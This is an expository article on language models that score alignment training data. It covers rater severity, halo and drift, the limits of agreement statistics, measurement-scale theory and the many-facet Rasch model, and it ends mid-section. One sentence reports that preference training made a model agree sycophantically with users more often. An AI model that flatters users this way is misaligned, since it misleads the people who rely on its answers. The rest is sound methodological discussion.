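# Severity, scale use and drift in language models that rate alignment data

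## How do language models rate training data, and how can a rater err?

Alignment data are the examples developers use to turn a pretrained language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers requests the way they want. Most are either instruction examples or preference pairs. An instruction example is a request with a good answer, which the model learns to reproduce in supervised fine-tuning. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one better than the other. Methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train the model to make the better response more likely relative to the worse one.

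Developers can generate hundreds of thousands of examples of either kind, but some are wrong, vague or repetitive. Paying people to read them all is slow and expensive, so developers often use another language model as the rater, or judge. The rater receives an example and a rating prompt (instructions, a rubric and an answer format) and returns a number. The meaning of that number varies. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026), a survey of the field, lists quality, difficulty, diversity and redundancy as the main properties of data, and finds no consensus on what "quality" means. Some researchers count diversity as part of quality, while others measure it separately.

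### From prompt to training set

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a complete pipeline of this sort, built by a Japanese organisation that develops open language models. The developers drew 50,000 mathematics problems from a public dataset. For each problem, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, wrote a chain of reasoning and a final answer at each of three levels of reasoning effort. A program dropped badly formatted outputs, and gpt-oss-120b screened out questions about the model's own identity. The same model then rated each remaining response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and only responses that scored 5 on all five were kept. Of the 50,000 problems, 27,040 passed every filter with a low-effort response, 35,774 with a medium-effort one and 31,363 with a high-effort one.

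The same problem may recur in the preference stage, since the developers sampled most of their preference prompts from the same datasets. The newly fine-tuned model writes four responses to each prompt, and gpt-oss-120b scores each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The highest-scoring response becomes the "chosen" one and the lowest the "rejected" one, with ties broken at random. The pair enters training only if the best score is above 6, the gap is at least 2 points and neither response is more than one and a half times as long as the other. Scores of 9, 8, 8 and 5 meet the score requirements, but scores of 6, 6, 5 and 3 do not, despite the 3-point gap, because the best score is not above 6. For the smaller of the two LLM-jp-4 models, this procedure produced 154,561 pairs.

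The same model wrote the fine-tuning answers, graded them, and graded the responses of the model trained on them, so any tendency it has as a rater enters the data more than once.

### What developers do with the scores

The simplest way to use a model's ratings is to keep only the examples that reach a cutoff. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, asked ChatGPT to score the 52,002 instruction examples of the Alpaca dataset from 0 to 5 for accuracy, and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. A model trained on these beat one trained on the full set in a human comparison, with 63 wins, 64 ties and 33 losses, although it did worse on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Lowering the cutoff from 4.5 to 4.0 raised the share of examples kept from 18% to 75%, or about 39,000. The 4.5 cutoff also removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of all examples, and the resulting model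 showed no advantage at coding. When Chen and colleagues tried Claude 2 as the rater, it gave whole points where ChatGPT had given half points, so a cutoff of 4.5 would keep only the examples it scored 5.

Cutoffs at or near the top of the scale are still common. *DKL* (2026), a method for teaching models new knowledge, used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and dropped everything below 10. This removed about 71% of the pairs that people had found ill-formed, and it cut one test set from 2,269 questions to 1,554. These were evaluation questions, but the filter works the same way on training data. Other rules combine raters. In *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), two judge models score each preference pair from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. A pair is kept automatically only if both judges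 vote to keep it and all eight scores are at least 3, so the stricter judge largely determines which pairs pass.

Examples that a model scores low can still be rewritten into useful training data. In *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rate about 300,000 instruction examples from 0 to 5, corrected the scores statistically, and set apart the examples that scored 2 or below. They then had the same model combine and rewrite these into 54,888 new examples. Three base models scored higher on average when trained on the rewritten set than when trained on all the originals, though some of that gain presumably comes from the model that did the rewriting.

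Top-k selection fixes the number of examples and uses the score only to rank them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, the work behind the DEITA models, multiplied a complexity score by a quality score and took the 6,000 or 10,000 examples with the highest products, skipping near-duplicates. When ChatGPT scored examples one at a time, it gave similar and very high scores to nearly everything. Four versions of an answer, each meant to improve on the last, all received 4.5. So they showed ChatGPT six versions of an example at once, had it rank and score them together, and trained a smaller model to predict the results. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational answers, a model trained on 6,000 examples picked by one-at-a-time quality ratings scored 5.61, compared with 5.84 for random picks. The ranking method gave 5.85 when it chose from the same 50,000-example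 subset as the one-at-a-time ratings, and 6.19 when it chose from the full pool.

*Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) still multiplies difficulty by quality. It first sorts examples into seven task types, uses different quality scorers for mathematics, code and other tasks, and holds the proportions of the types fixed, which prevents the kind of loss in coding that the Alpaca filter caused. Difficulty can also be estimated from attempts at the task instead of rated directly. *Vela* (2026) kept tasks on which a model's mean score over four tries was between 0.2 and 0.8.

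The last main use is choosing between responses. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four responses to each of 63,967 instructions from a pool of 17 models and had GPT-4 score them from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the ratings more stable, they gave GPT-4 a written standard for every score, asked it for a rationale for each rating, and put all four responses in a single prompt so that it would judge them by the same standard. The developers of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, argue that the value of a pair of responses depends mainly on the gap between them, and they paired completions with even worse ones to widen it.

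How developers build the pairs can change the model's character as well as its skill. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often after preference training as before. The model did so less often when it trained only on the pairs GPT-4.1 had judged than when it trained only on pairs built by the contrast heuristic.

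### Five ways a rater can err

People who grade exams also differ in how they rate, and educational measurement has terms for these differences. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that score essays, applies several of these terms to language models. The examples in this table are invented.

| Effect | Meaning | Example in data rating |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | A tendency to give lower scores than other raters to material of the same quality (the opposite is leniency) | One model gives 3 to correct but plain answers that other models score 4 |
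| Central tendency | A tendency to avoid the ends of the scale | A rater gives 3 out of 5 both to a flawless proof and to an off-topic reply |
| Halo | The influence of one overall impression on scores that should be separate | A polished answer with a wrong date gets 5 for accuracy |
| Inconsistency | Different scores for the same material on repeated calls | An example gets 5 on one call and 3 on an identical second call |
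| Drift | A change in how a rater scores the same material over time or after a model update | After an update, the share of 5s in an unchanged dataset falls from 40% to 25% |

Each effect causes problems at a different point in the pipeline. Severity matters most where there is a cutoff. Halo undermines rules that require high marks on several dimensions. If one impression drives all five of the scores in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, then five 5s provide little more evidence of quality than one. Inconsistency makes selection partly random for examples near the cutoff. Drift means that two halves of a dataset, rated a month apart, may have been held to different standards.

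Rater effects can be hard to tell apart from real properties of the data. If one model gives mostly 3s, the data may simply be mediocre. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), who developed a way to correct such scores, had three models rate the same 300,000 examples from 0 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave mostly 3s, while GPT-4o-mini spread its scores more. Because all three rated the same examples, at least some of the difference must come from the raters. Models also make plain mistakes that fit none of the five headings. In the same work, GPT-4 gave 5 to a response denying that Donald Trump had been shot in 2024, and a human gave it 1.

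### Correlation is not equality

Developers commonly vouch for a rater by comparing its scores with human scores and reporting how well the two agree. Suppose a human and two raters, X and Y, score five examples from 1 to 5:

| Example | Human | Rater X | Rater Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Rater X scores every example exactly one point below the human, yet the Pearson correlation between them is 1, the highest possible value. The formula subtracts each rater's own average before comparing the scores, which removes the difference in severity. Subtracting the human's average of 3.8 and X's average of 2.8 leaves the same values for both: 1.2, 1.2, 0.2, −0.8 and −1.8.

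A rater's severity matters when the developer uses a cutoff. With a cutoff of 4, the human keeps A, B and C, and X keeps only A and B. With a cutoff of 5, the human keeps two examples and X keeps none. If the developer wants the best two, X and the human choose the same ones. But severity can change a ranking that combines this score with another. If examples are ranked by quality times complexity, one with quality 2 and complexity 5 (product 10) beats one with quality 4 and complexity 2 (product 8). If the rater is a point stricter on quality, the products become 5 and 6 and the order flips.

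Other statistics give other verdicts on the same numbers. Cohen's kappa measures exact agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of identical scores, and $p_e$ is the share expected if the two raters scored independently with their actual score frequencies. X and the human never give the same score, so $p_o = 0$. Their score frequencies give $p_e = 0.16$, so kappa is −0.19, which is worse than chance. Raters X and Y are both off by one point on average, even though Y gives every example a 4 and its scores therefore don't distinguish good examples from bad ones.

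Research on grading other kinds of work describes two problems. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, notes that a judge that is stricter or more lenient than human graders by a constant amount can correlate highly with them even when its scores are far from theirs, so a high correlation does not guarantee agreement on who passes. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) warns that a judge's scores can also be close to human scores but rank the work poorly, and therefore reports both absolute error and rank agreement. It also notes that agreement with a noisy human reference cannot mean the same as agreement with a stable one.

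For preference pairs, the usual measure is the percentage of verdicts that match a human's, which can make a rater look more reliable than it is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench comparisons, where the verdict is A, B or a tie. Raw agreement exceeded kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, by 38.6 percentage points on average. In that test, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. The paper attributes the gap to the balanced mix of verdicts, but this is hard to reconcile with its own numbers. By the standard formula, they imply chance agreement of about 71%, whereas an even three-way split would give 33%. Whatever its cause, the gap is a good reason not to take percentage agreement at face value.

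Reporting more agreement statistics has limited value. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared Pearson correlation, Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha (another chance-corrected measure) across several judge models, and found broadly similar patterns that gave little indication of why a model and the humans disagreed. A correlation of 0.5 may come from random inconsistency, from scores bunched in the middle, or from a consistent but different standard of quality. Averaging repeated calls helps with random inconsistency but doesn't correct a different standard. An agreement figure also applies only to the rater version, rating prompt and sample of examples used to measure it, so it cannot rule out drift after the next update.

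Separating these causes requires several raters to score the same examples and a statistical model that estimates each cause individually. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva, 2026) did this for nine language models and a pool of human raters, using online comments from a corpus built to measure hate speech. The models differed systematically from the humans in severity and in how they used the rating scale, and standard evaluation would have hidden most of this. The differences may not be the same size for training examples, but standard evaluation would hide them in the same way, because its arithmetic does not depend on the material being rated.

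## When does a score count as a measurement?

Calling one rater stricter than another assumes that both are scoring the same property and using the numbers in a comparable way. A language model's scores might not meet these conditions. At a minimum, a sound scale needs a defined property and a consistent order, so that the better of two examples gets the higher score on every call. Depending on the selection rule, the scale may also need properties such as equal steps between neighbouring scores, or a fixed point that means the same thing for every rater.

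### Stevens's scale types

The usual vocabulary comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. A British committee had spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure human sensation, with Stevens's loudness scale as its test case, and ended without agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

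Numbers on a nominal scale are only labels, like those on football shirts, so any one-to-one swap keeps the information. An ordinal scale records order, so any relabelling that keeps the order keeps the information. The hardness scale for minerals is ordinal because a harder mineral scratches a softer one, but the numbers don't show how much harder it is. On an interval scale, equal differences in number stand for equal differences in the property. Celsius is an interval scale with an arbitrary zero, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, and the only change it allows is a change of unit.

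*On Measurement Scales* (2022) states the standard view that a conclusion drawn from scores is valid only if it stays true under every relabelling the scale allows.

### What each selection rule needs

| Selection rule | What the scores need | A change that could alter the selection |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k by one rater | A consistent order | Swapping the order of two scores |
| Fixed cutoff | Order and a stable origin | Scoring everything a point lower |
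| Average of several scores, or a minimum gap between two | Equal units | Stretching the step from 4 to 5 |
| Quality multiplied by difficulty | A meaningful zero on both scales | Numbering the scales 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 |
| Any of these, with the pool split between raters | Comparisons that do not depend on the rater | Sending an example to a different rater |

Top-k selection by a single rater works on an ordinal scale. Renumbering the scores 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 10, 11 and 50 would leave the same k examples on top. But the rater does have to tell examples apart. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) audited 33 judge configurations on AI responses to workplace tasks. Workers with experience in the relevant occupations had rated the responses from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 70B gave the two responses different scores in only 5.1% of the pairs whose worker ratings differed. Most of a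 top-k list from such a rater would be chosen by breaking ties.

A cutoff also requires a stable origin, meaning a fixed point from which scores are counted, but it does not require equal units. If every 4 becomes a 40 and the cutoff moves from 4 to 40, the same examples pass. Shifting the scores without moving the cutoff can change which examples pass, as when Rater X in the earlier example scored everything a point below the human.

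The judges that Lyu and Thompson audited had this problem on a larger scale. Twenty-five of the 33 configurations ordered at least 60% of pairs the way the workers did, counting a tie as half right. Yet the share of responses they judged acceptable (a score of 7 or more) ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%, compared with 61.1% for the workers. Matching the workers' average score does not ensure a similar share either. One configuration of gpt-oss-120b had a mean within 0.12 points of theirs but accepted 17.3 percentage points more responses, because its scores bunched near the threshold. The range of acceptance rates could well be different for training examples.

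Averaging scores requires equal units. Suppose three judges each score two training examples, P and Q, from 1 to 5, and we then relabel every 5 as a 7, which doesn't change the order of the scores.

| Example | Original scores | Average | Relabelled scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 3, 5 | 3.67 | 3, 3, 7 | 4.33 |
| Q | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |

Q wins before the relabelling and P wins after it. The second set of labels is plausible, because if the rubric reserves 5 for a flawless answer, the step from 4 to 5 may well be longer than the step from 3 to 4. If the scale is only ordinal, the scores give no reason to prefer either set of labels. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating ordinal scores as interval data can invert estimated effects, and that collecting more data will not correct the mistake.

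Some comparisons of averages hold even if the steps between scores are unequal. When the scores for P and Q are each sorted from lowest to highest, and Q's score is at least as high as P's in every position and higher in at least one, no order-preserving relabelling can give P the higher average. For example, 4, 4, 5 has a higher average than 3, 3, 5 whatever the size of the steps. Economists call the general condition first-order stochastic dominance, and *On Measurement Scales* points out that no weaker condition is enough for a purely ordinal scale.

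The same article argues that few real scales are purely ordinal, because people usually know something about the steps. In the example above, P overtakes Q only if the step from 4 to 5 is more than twice as long as the step from 3 to 4. A developer who has good reason to think it isn't can trust the original averages. Stevens thought that averages of ordinal scores are wrong to the extent that the steps are unequal, but he conceded that averaging them often "leads to fruitful results". Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using Stevens's categories to decide which statistics are allowed. *Identification and Scaling of Latent Variables in Ordinal Factor Analysis* (2025) works out the constraints under which a statistical model of ordinal scores predicts exactly their plain average, so taking an average amounts to accepting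 those constraints.

The 2-point gap in the LLM-jp-4 preference filter also assumes equal units, since a 9 against a 7 counts as the same difference as a 7 against a 5.

Multiplying two scores, as DEITA does with complexity and quality, requires even more of the scale. A stricter rater can reverse the order of two products, and so can numbering both scales from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5. On the original numbering, an example with quality 5 and complexity 1 gets a product of 5, which beats the 4 for an example with 2 on both. On the new numbering, the products are 0 and 1, so the second example ranks higher. Changing the unit preserves the order because it multiplies every product by the same factor, but moving the zero can change the order. It is hard to say what zero quality would be, and whoever writes the rubric chooses the lowest number on the scale arbitrarily.

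### Equal units without laying things end to end

Length has equal units because people can lay rods end to end and see that two short ones match a long one. The quality of answers can't be added this way, since joining two mediocre answers doesn't make a good one. In 1964 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey showed that a scale can have equal units without this kind of physical addition. Their theory, additive conjoint measurement, relies on how two factors jointly order a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of a gas, whose volume depends on its temperature and pressure. If the ordering of the volumes meets certain conditions, one can build additive scales for temperature and pressure without first measuring volume.

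The condition that does most of the work goes by the name of double cancellation. Suppose many raters check three examples against three criteria, and these are the shares of raters who pass them:

| | Criterion x (strict) | Criterion y | Criterion z (easy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example a | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Example b | 20% | 45% | 80% |
| Example c | 60% | 70% | 90% |

The order here is perfect. Every criterion ranks the examples a, b, c from worst to best, and every example does worst on x and best on z. Now try to explain the table by giving each row and each column a number, so that a higher total always means a higher pass rate. Example a on criterion y (30%) beats b on x (20%), and b on z (80%) beats c on y (70%). Adding those two inequalities and cancelling what appears on both sides fixes a third:

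$$a + y > b + x \quad\text{and}\quad b + z > c + y \quad\Rightarrow\quad a + z > c + x$$

But a on z gets 50% and c on x gets 60%, so no set of numbers can fit an additive scale, however one stretches the percentages. The examples have an order, but this table cannot give them additive units. Passing the check would not have proved that the scale is additive either, because double cancellation is necessary for an additive scale but not sufficient.

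Real pass rates are noisy, and Luce and Tukey's theory doesn't account for noise. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer (1979) proposed a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch as a practical version of the theory. In its simplest form, the log-odds that a person answers a question correctly equal the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The difficulty cancels out when comparing two people on the same question, so the gap between their log-odds is the same for every question. Rasch called this specific objectivity, and later writers call it invariance. For data rating, it means that the gap in quality between two examples should not depend on which rater scored them.

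Rasch's followers treat invariance as a requirement that data can fail to meet. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which describes the development of a physics test in this tradition, argues that if the answers don't fit the model, the developers should revise the test rather than the model. Most statisticians would instead try a more flexible model. A developer of training data who followed the paper's advice would rewrite a criterion or drop a rater.

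Invariance is harder to satisfy than agreement on order. Sachdeva built separate scales from human and language-model ratings of online comments, and the two scales ranked the comments similarly (rank correlation 0.916). But the survey questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the language models' scale than on the human one. A top-k list would therefore look similar on either scale, but the same distance at the severe end would not mean the same thing on both.

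### Does a good fit show that the units are equal?

Advocates of the Rasch model often say that a score counts as a measurement when the data fit the model. *Promoting the Rasch Model* claims that one can then infer an interval-scaled measure of the latent variable from a simple count of successes. The psychologist Joel Michell has disputed this for decades. In *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, Michell (2008) distinguishes order from quantity. If an attribute is a quantity, its levels are sums of other levels, as 5 metres is the sum of 2 metres and 3 metres. An attribute can be ordered without having this structure, so whether ability or attitude has it is an empirical question, and Michell objects that psychometricians assume the answer.

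In his view, a good fit doesn't supply it, because people build tests by starting with a pool of questions and discarding the ones that fit badly. With enough discarding, they could make a test that fits almost any model, so the fit shows their persistence more than the structure of the attribute. The data in the Perline paper give some support to this doubt. Perline and colleagues applied the Rasch model to nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as employment and prior convictions, which the US parole board used in its decisions. The overall fit looked fine, and the estimates for people correlated at 0.997 with those from a separate conjoint method. Yet the difficulty of six of the nine items varied across groups of people with different total scores, a failure of invariance that the overall fit statistic had missed.

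Michell also points out a paradox in Rasch's model, which is that better observation would yield less measurement. The model derives distances from uncertainty, placing two examples close together when raters pass them at nearly the same rate. If there were no error, an example above the bar would always pass and one below it would always fail, so only the order would remain. He compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through haze and loses them when the haze clears. A developer with a panel of perfectly consistent judge models would likewise have the order of the examples but not the distances between them.

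Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, had answered an earlier version of the charge. They argue that no scientist tests a hypothesis in isolation. A Rasch analysis tests the assumption that the property is quantitative together with other assumptions, such as that only one property drives the answers, and psychometricians often reject such models. Borsboom and Mellenbergh regard the latent variable as a hypothesis that explains the scores, much as other sciences explain observations by things nobody can see. They also doubt that additive structure is essential. A question might be harder for very able people, because they look for a complicated answer, and still be informative about ability.

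Rasch theorists have tended to reply that Michell asks for something that doesn't exist. In an online exchange with Ward, Mike Linacre, whose software many Rasch analysts use, says that the method needs only an attribute that one thing can have more of than another. On this view, people construct quantities rather than find them in nature. *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008) takes the middle position that fitting a Rasch model could in principle give a conjoint measurement but does not do so automatically.

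Others defend latent scales only on the grounds that they are useful. *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* describes latent variables as technical tools for tasks such as putting different tests on one scale. It adds that many decisions based on tests are binary or use only a coarse ordering.

Tuerlinckx (2024), in *A geometrical perspective on parametric psychometric models*, gives a calculation that helps to narrow the dispute. Replacing each ability $\theta$ in the Rasch model with $\xi = e^{\theta}$, and rewriting the formula to match, leaves every predicted probability unchanged. But abilities of 0, 1 and 2, which were evenly spaced, become 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Since both versions make the same predictions, no set of answers can show which spacing is right. An advocate of the Rasch model can still prefer the original scale, on which each extra unit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.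 This makes the units equal in log-odds, but whether they are also equal in quality is a separate question.

The choice between the two versions of the scale matters little for most filtering of training data. A top-k list based on latent quality is the same on either version, and a cutoff selects the same items if the developer converts it to the version in use. Only someone who averages or subtracts latent scores has to choose a version, and that choice is a convention.

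### Reliable scores of the wrong thing

Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings agree. Validity is the degree to which the scores reflect the intended property, for the intended use. A program that gives an answer one point for every hundred words is perfectly reliable, and its scale has equal units and a true zero, but its scores are not a valid measure of accuracy.

Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability, but people easily mistake it for evidence of validity. Niu, Bradley and colleagues note in *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments* that raters can be highly consistent while sharing the same bias. Judge models trained on similar text seem likely to do so. Agreement with humans is better evidence of validity, but not proof of it. Lyu and Thompson trained a simple statistical baseline on 36,649 worker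 ratings, using only the weighted word frequencies of each response and no information about the task or occupation. It ordered pairs correctly 64.3% of the time, against 65.8% for the best judge model. This shows that a rater can reach that level of agreement without checking whether the work is right. It doesn't prove that the judges relied on vocabulary, because the baseline had far more human ratings to learn from than most of them did.

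### What could "quality" name?

Scores can be valid only if there is a property for them to measure. The hate-speech scale in Sachdeva is based on a written description of such a property, which ranges from neutral or supportive speech through disrespect, insult and dehumanization to calls for genocide. The survey questions target different points in this range. People may disagree about where a comment belongs, but they know what it would mean for one comment to be further along than another.

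A rubric for training data that mixes accuracy, style and rarity gives no such account. If a common question has a flawless answer and an unusual question has an answer with a small error, neither example is higher in quality until someone decides how much accuracy a given amount of rarity is worth. Rarity also depends on the rest of the dataset, so a score that includes it can't be invariant to which other examples are in the pool. Adding a hundred near-copies of an example lowers its rarity, even though the example itself hasn't changed.

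The single property could be usefulness, meaning how much a model would improve by training on the example. This is probably what developers care about most. But usefulness depends on the model and on what else it trains on, and a rater can't observe it by reading the example. A quality score would then be a forecast, and checking it would require training models.

Another acceptable option is to treat the total as an index, like the points in a decathlon. The developer then has to choose the weights, and no analysis of the ratings can show which weights are correct. The separate scores for accuracy and style still have to be valid measurements.

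Analysts can test whether a set of scores reflects one property or several. One method that Niu and colleagues list is to fit a one-dimensional Rasch model and look for patterns in what it leaves unexplained. When the raters are language models, finding no such patterns does not show that the examples vary in only one property, because a judge with a strong halo effect will produce accuracy and style ratings that rise and fall together whatever the examples are like. To tell whether the single dimension comes from the examples or the judge, a developer needs examples made to differ in only one respect, such as the same correct proof in clear and in clumsy prose.

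## How does the many-facet Rasch model separate severity from quality?

A low score can come from a weak example or from a strict rater, and a single score can't show which. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two by using a grid of scores, which shows each rater's scores on many examples and each example's scores from many raters. Mike Linacre published the model in 1989, and it has become common in language testing. Thomas Eckes explains the method in a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), using data from a German writing test that 18 trained raters marked.

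### From log-odds to scores

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. Rasch's original model deals with a single either-or choice, between a right and a wrong answer. A rater with a 1 to 5 scale faces four such choices, one between each pair of neighbouring scores. For the choice between a score of $k$ and the score just below it, the many-facet model is

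$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k$$

- $\theta$ is the latent quality of the example.
- $\delta$ is the difficulty of the scoring dimension. If high marks are harder to get for accuracy than for fluency, accuracy has the higher $\delta$.
- $\alpha$ is the severity of the rater.
- $\tau_k$ is the category threshold for the step from $k-1$ to $k$. The two scores are equally likely when $\theta-\delta-\alpha$ equals $\tau_k$.

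All four terms are in logits. Quality is the only one with a plus sign, so raising any of the others makes the lower score more likely. Some analysts flip the sign of $\alpha$ and report leniency instead. The everyday sense of "severe" can mislead when high scores are bad. In the hate-speech ratings that Sachdeva analysed, a higher score means a more hateful comment, so a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful.

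The equation gives only the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring scores. To get the probabilities themselves, we give the lowest score a weight of 1. Each higher score's weight is the weight of the score below it times $e$ to the power of that step's log-odds. We then divide each weight by the total. For instance, two raters might score an example of quality 1.0 on a dimension of difficulty 0, with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Rater A has a severity of −0.5 and rater B a severity of 0.8.

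| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: log-odds against the score below | – | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Rater A: weight | 1 | 20.1 | 148.4 | 403.4 | 403.4 |
| Rater A: probability | 0.001 | 0.021 | 0.152 | 0.413 | 0.413 |
| Rater B: log-odds against the score below | – | 1.7 | 0.7 | −0.3 | −1.3 |
| Rater B: weight | 1 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Rater B: probability | 0.036 | 0.196 | 0.395 | 0.293 | 0.080 |

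Weighting each score by its probability gives an expected score of about 4.22 from A and 3.18 from B. With a cutoff of 4, the example has an 83% chance of entering the training set if A rates it and a 37% chance if B does.

In every column, A's log-odds exceed B's by 1.3, the difference between their severities. Because the model is invariant, the gap would be the same for any other example.

The gap is constant in logits but varies in points. For an excellent example of quality 4.0, the expected scores are 4.95 and 4.83, only 0.12 apart. Adding a point to all of B's scores would roughly correct the first example but put the second well above the top of the scale.

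### Estimating quality and severity

Nobody observes these quantities directly, so a program searches for the values that make the observed scores most probable. If the same raters score every example on the same dimensions, an example's total score contains all the information about its quality, so ranking by latent quality gives the same order as ranking by the plain average. The Rasch model therefore changes a top-k list only if different raters scored different examples or some scores are missing.

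If every rater gives an example a 5, the model has no best finite estimate of its quality, because the probability of those scores keeps rising as the estimate rises. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted the model to ratings of news summaries and kept such estimates finite by adding a small penalty on large values. The penalty doesn't show which perfect-scoring example is better, so the model could not rank the responses kept by the fine-tuning filter in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, which accepts only those with five 5s.

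The analyst also has to choose a zero point for the scale. Adding 1 to every quality and 1 to every severity leaves all the predictions unchanged, because only the difference enters the equation. Eckes set the average severity of the raters to zero. *LLM Judges as Raters* gave the human score a severity of zero, so each judge's severity is its distance from the human standard. Setting the average judge's severity to zero instead left the order of the judges and the distances between them unchanged. Sachdeva fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at values from human ratings, and estimated only the language models' severities and the thresholds.

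The fitted model can be used to estimate the score an example would get from a rater of average severity, which testers call a fair average. For the example in the table, the fair average is 3.87 if the average severity is zero. In the writing test, one candidate was rated by the two strictest of the 18 raters and averaged 4.33. The candidate's fair average was 4.84, enough for a higher grade. Using fair averages would have changed the grades of 17.3% of the candidates.

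### Raters need examples in common

Suppose a developer divides a dataset between two judge models. Judge X averages 3.2 on the first half and judge Y averages 3.8 on the second. Either X is stricter or the first half is worse, and the scores can't show which. Adding 1 to both X's severity and the quality of every item in the first half would not change any predicted score, so more data of the same kind would not help.

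The raters have to be linked, directly or through other raters, by examples that they have both scored. The Council of Europe chapter compares several designs, which carry over to training data like this:

| Design | Which severities can be compared? |
|---|---|
| Every rater scores every example | All, with the greatest precision |
| Three of four raters score each example, in varying combinations | All |
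| Each rater scores a separate batch, plus one example that everyone scores | All, but the comparison rests on that one example |
| Raters 1 and 2 share one batch, raters 3 and 4 another | 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 |

In the writing test, a single rater linked the other 17 by marking two essays from each of their piles. Without that rater, the panel would have split into three groups with no common scale. Such links make it possible to compare raters' severity, but not necessarily with precision. The standard error of the severity estimate was 0.30 logits for a rater with 60 ratings and 0.15 for another with 204.

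Random assignment is a partial substitute. If the developer shuffles the dataset before dividing it, the halves should be about equally good, so a difference in average scores suggests that the judges differ in severity. This inference depends on the shuffling rather than the Rasch model, and it fails if the halves come from different sources or the developer switches to a new judge between batches.

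Having several judges score the same items costs much less with language models than with people. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 judges each scored the same 977 Brazilian essays three times, and all 110,571 calls in the project cost about $460. With no scores missing, the Rasch model ranked the judges' severity in the same order as their raw averages did. A developer who has every judge score the same sample can therefore compare severity without a Rasch model, which is most useful when some judges haven't scored every item.

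### Does the model fit?

For any score $x$, the fitted model gives an expected score $E$ and a variance $W$. The residual is $x - E$, and dividing it by $\sqrt{W}$ gives the standardized residual. Analysts usually treat a standardized residual above 2 or below −2 as surprising. For rater A in the worked example, $E$ is 4.22 and $W$ is 0.61, so a score of 2 would have a standardized residual of −2.8 and would count as surprising.

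Two statistics summarize a rater's residuals:

$$\text{outfit}=\frac{1}{N}\sum\frac{(x-E)^2}{W}\qquad\qquad\text{infit}=\frac{\sum(x-E)^2}{\sum W}$$

Outfit and infit should both be close to 1. A few bizarre scores can change outfit a lot. The single 2 above, for example, would add 8.1 to a sum whose terms should average 1. Infit gives less weight to scores with a small variance, so it better reflects a rater's general consistency. Linacre's rule of thumb is to accept values from 0.5 to 1.5, and stricter analysts use 0.7 to 1.3. A high value means that the rater is erratic. A low value means that the scores vary less than the model predicts, which in people can be a sign of central tendency, halo or copying from a colleague. Neither statistic can be used to detect an error that every rater makes, because the expected scores come from the whole panel.

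Separation reliability describes how well the ratings distinguish the examples. It is the share of the variance in the estimates that is not due to estimation error:

$$R=\frac{\text{variance of estimates}-\text{average squared standard error}}{\text{variance of estimates}}$$

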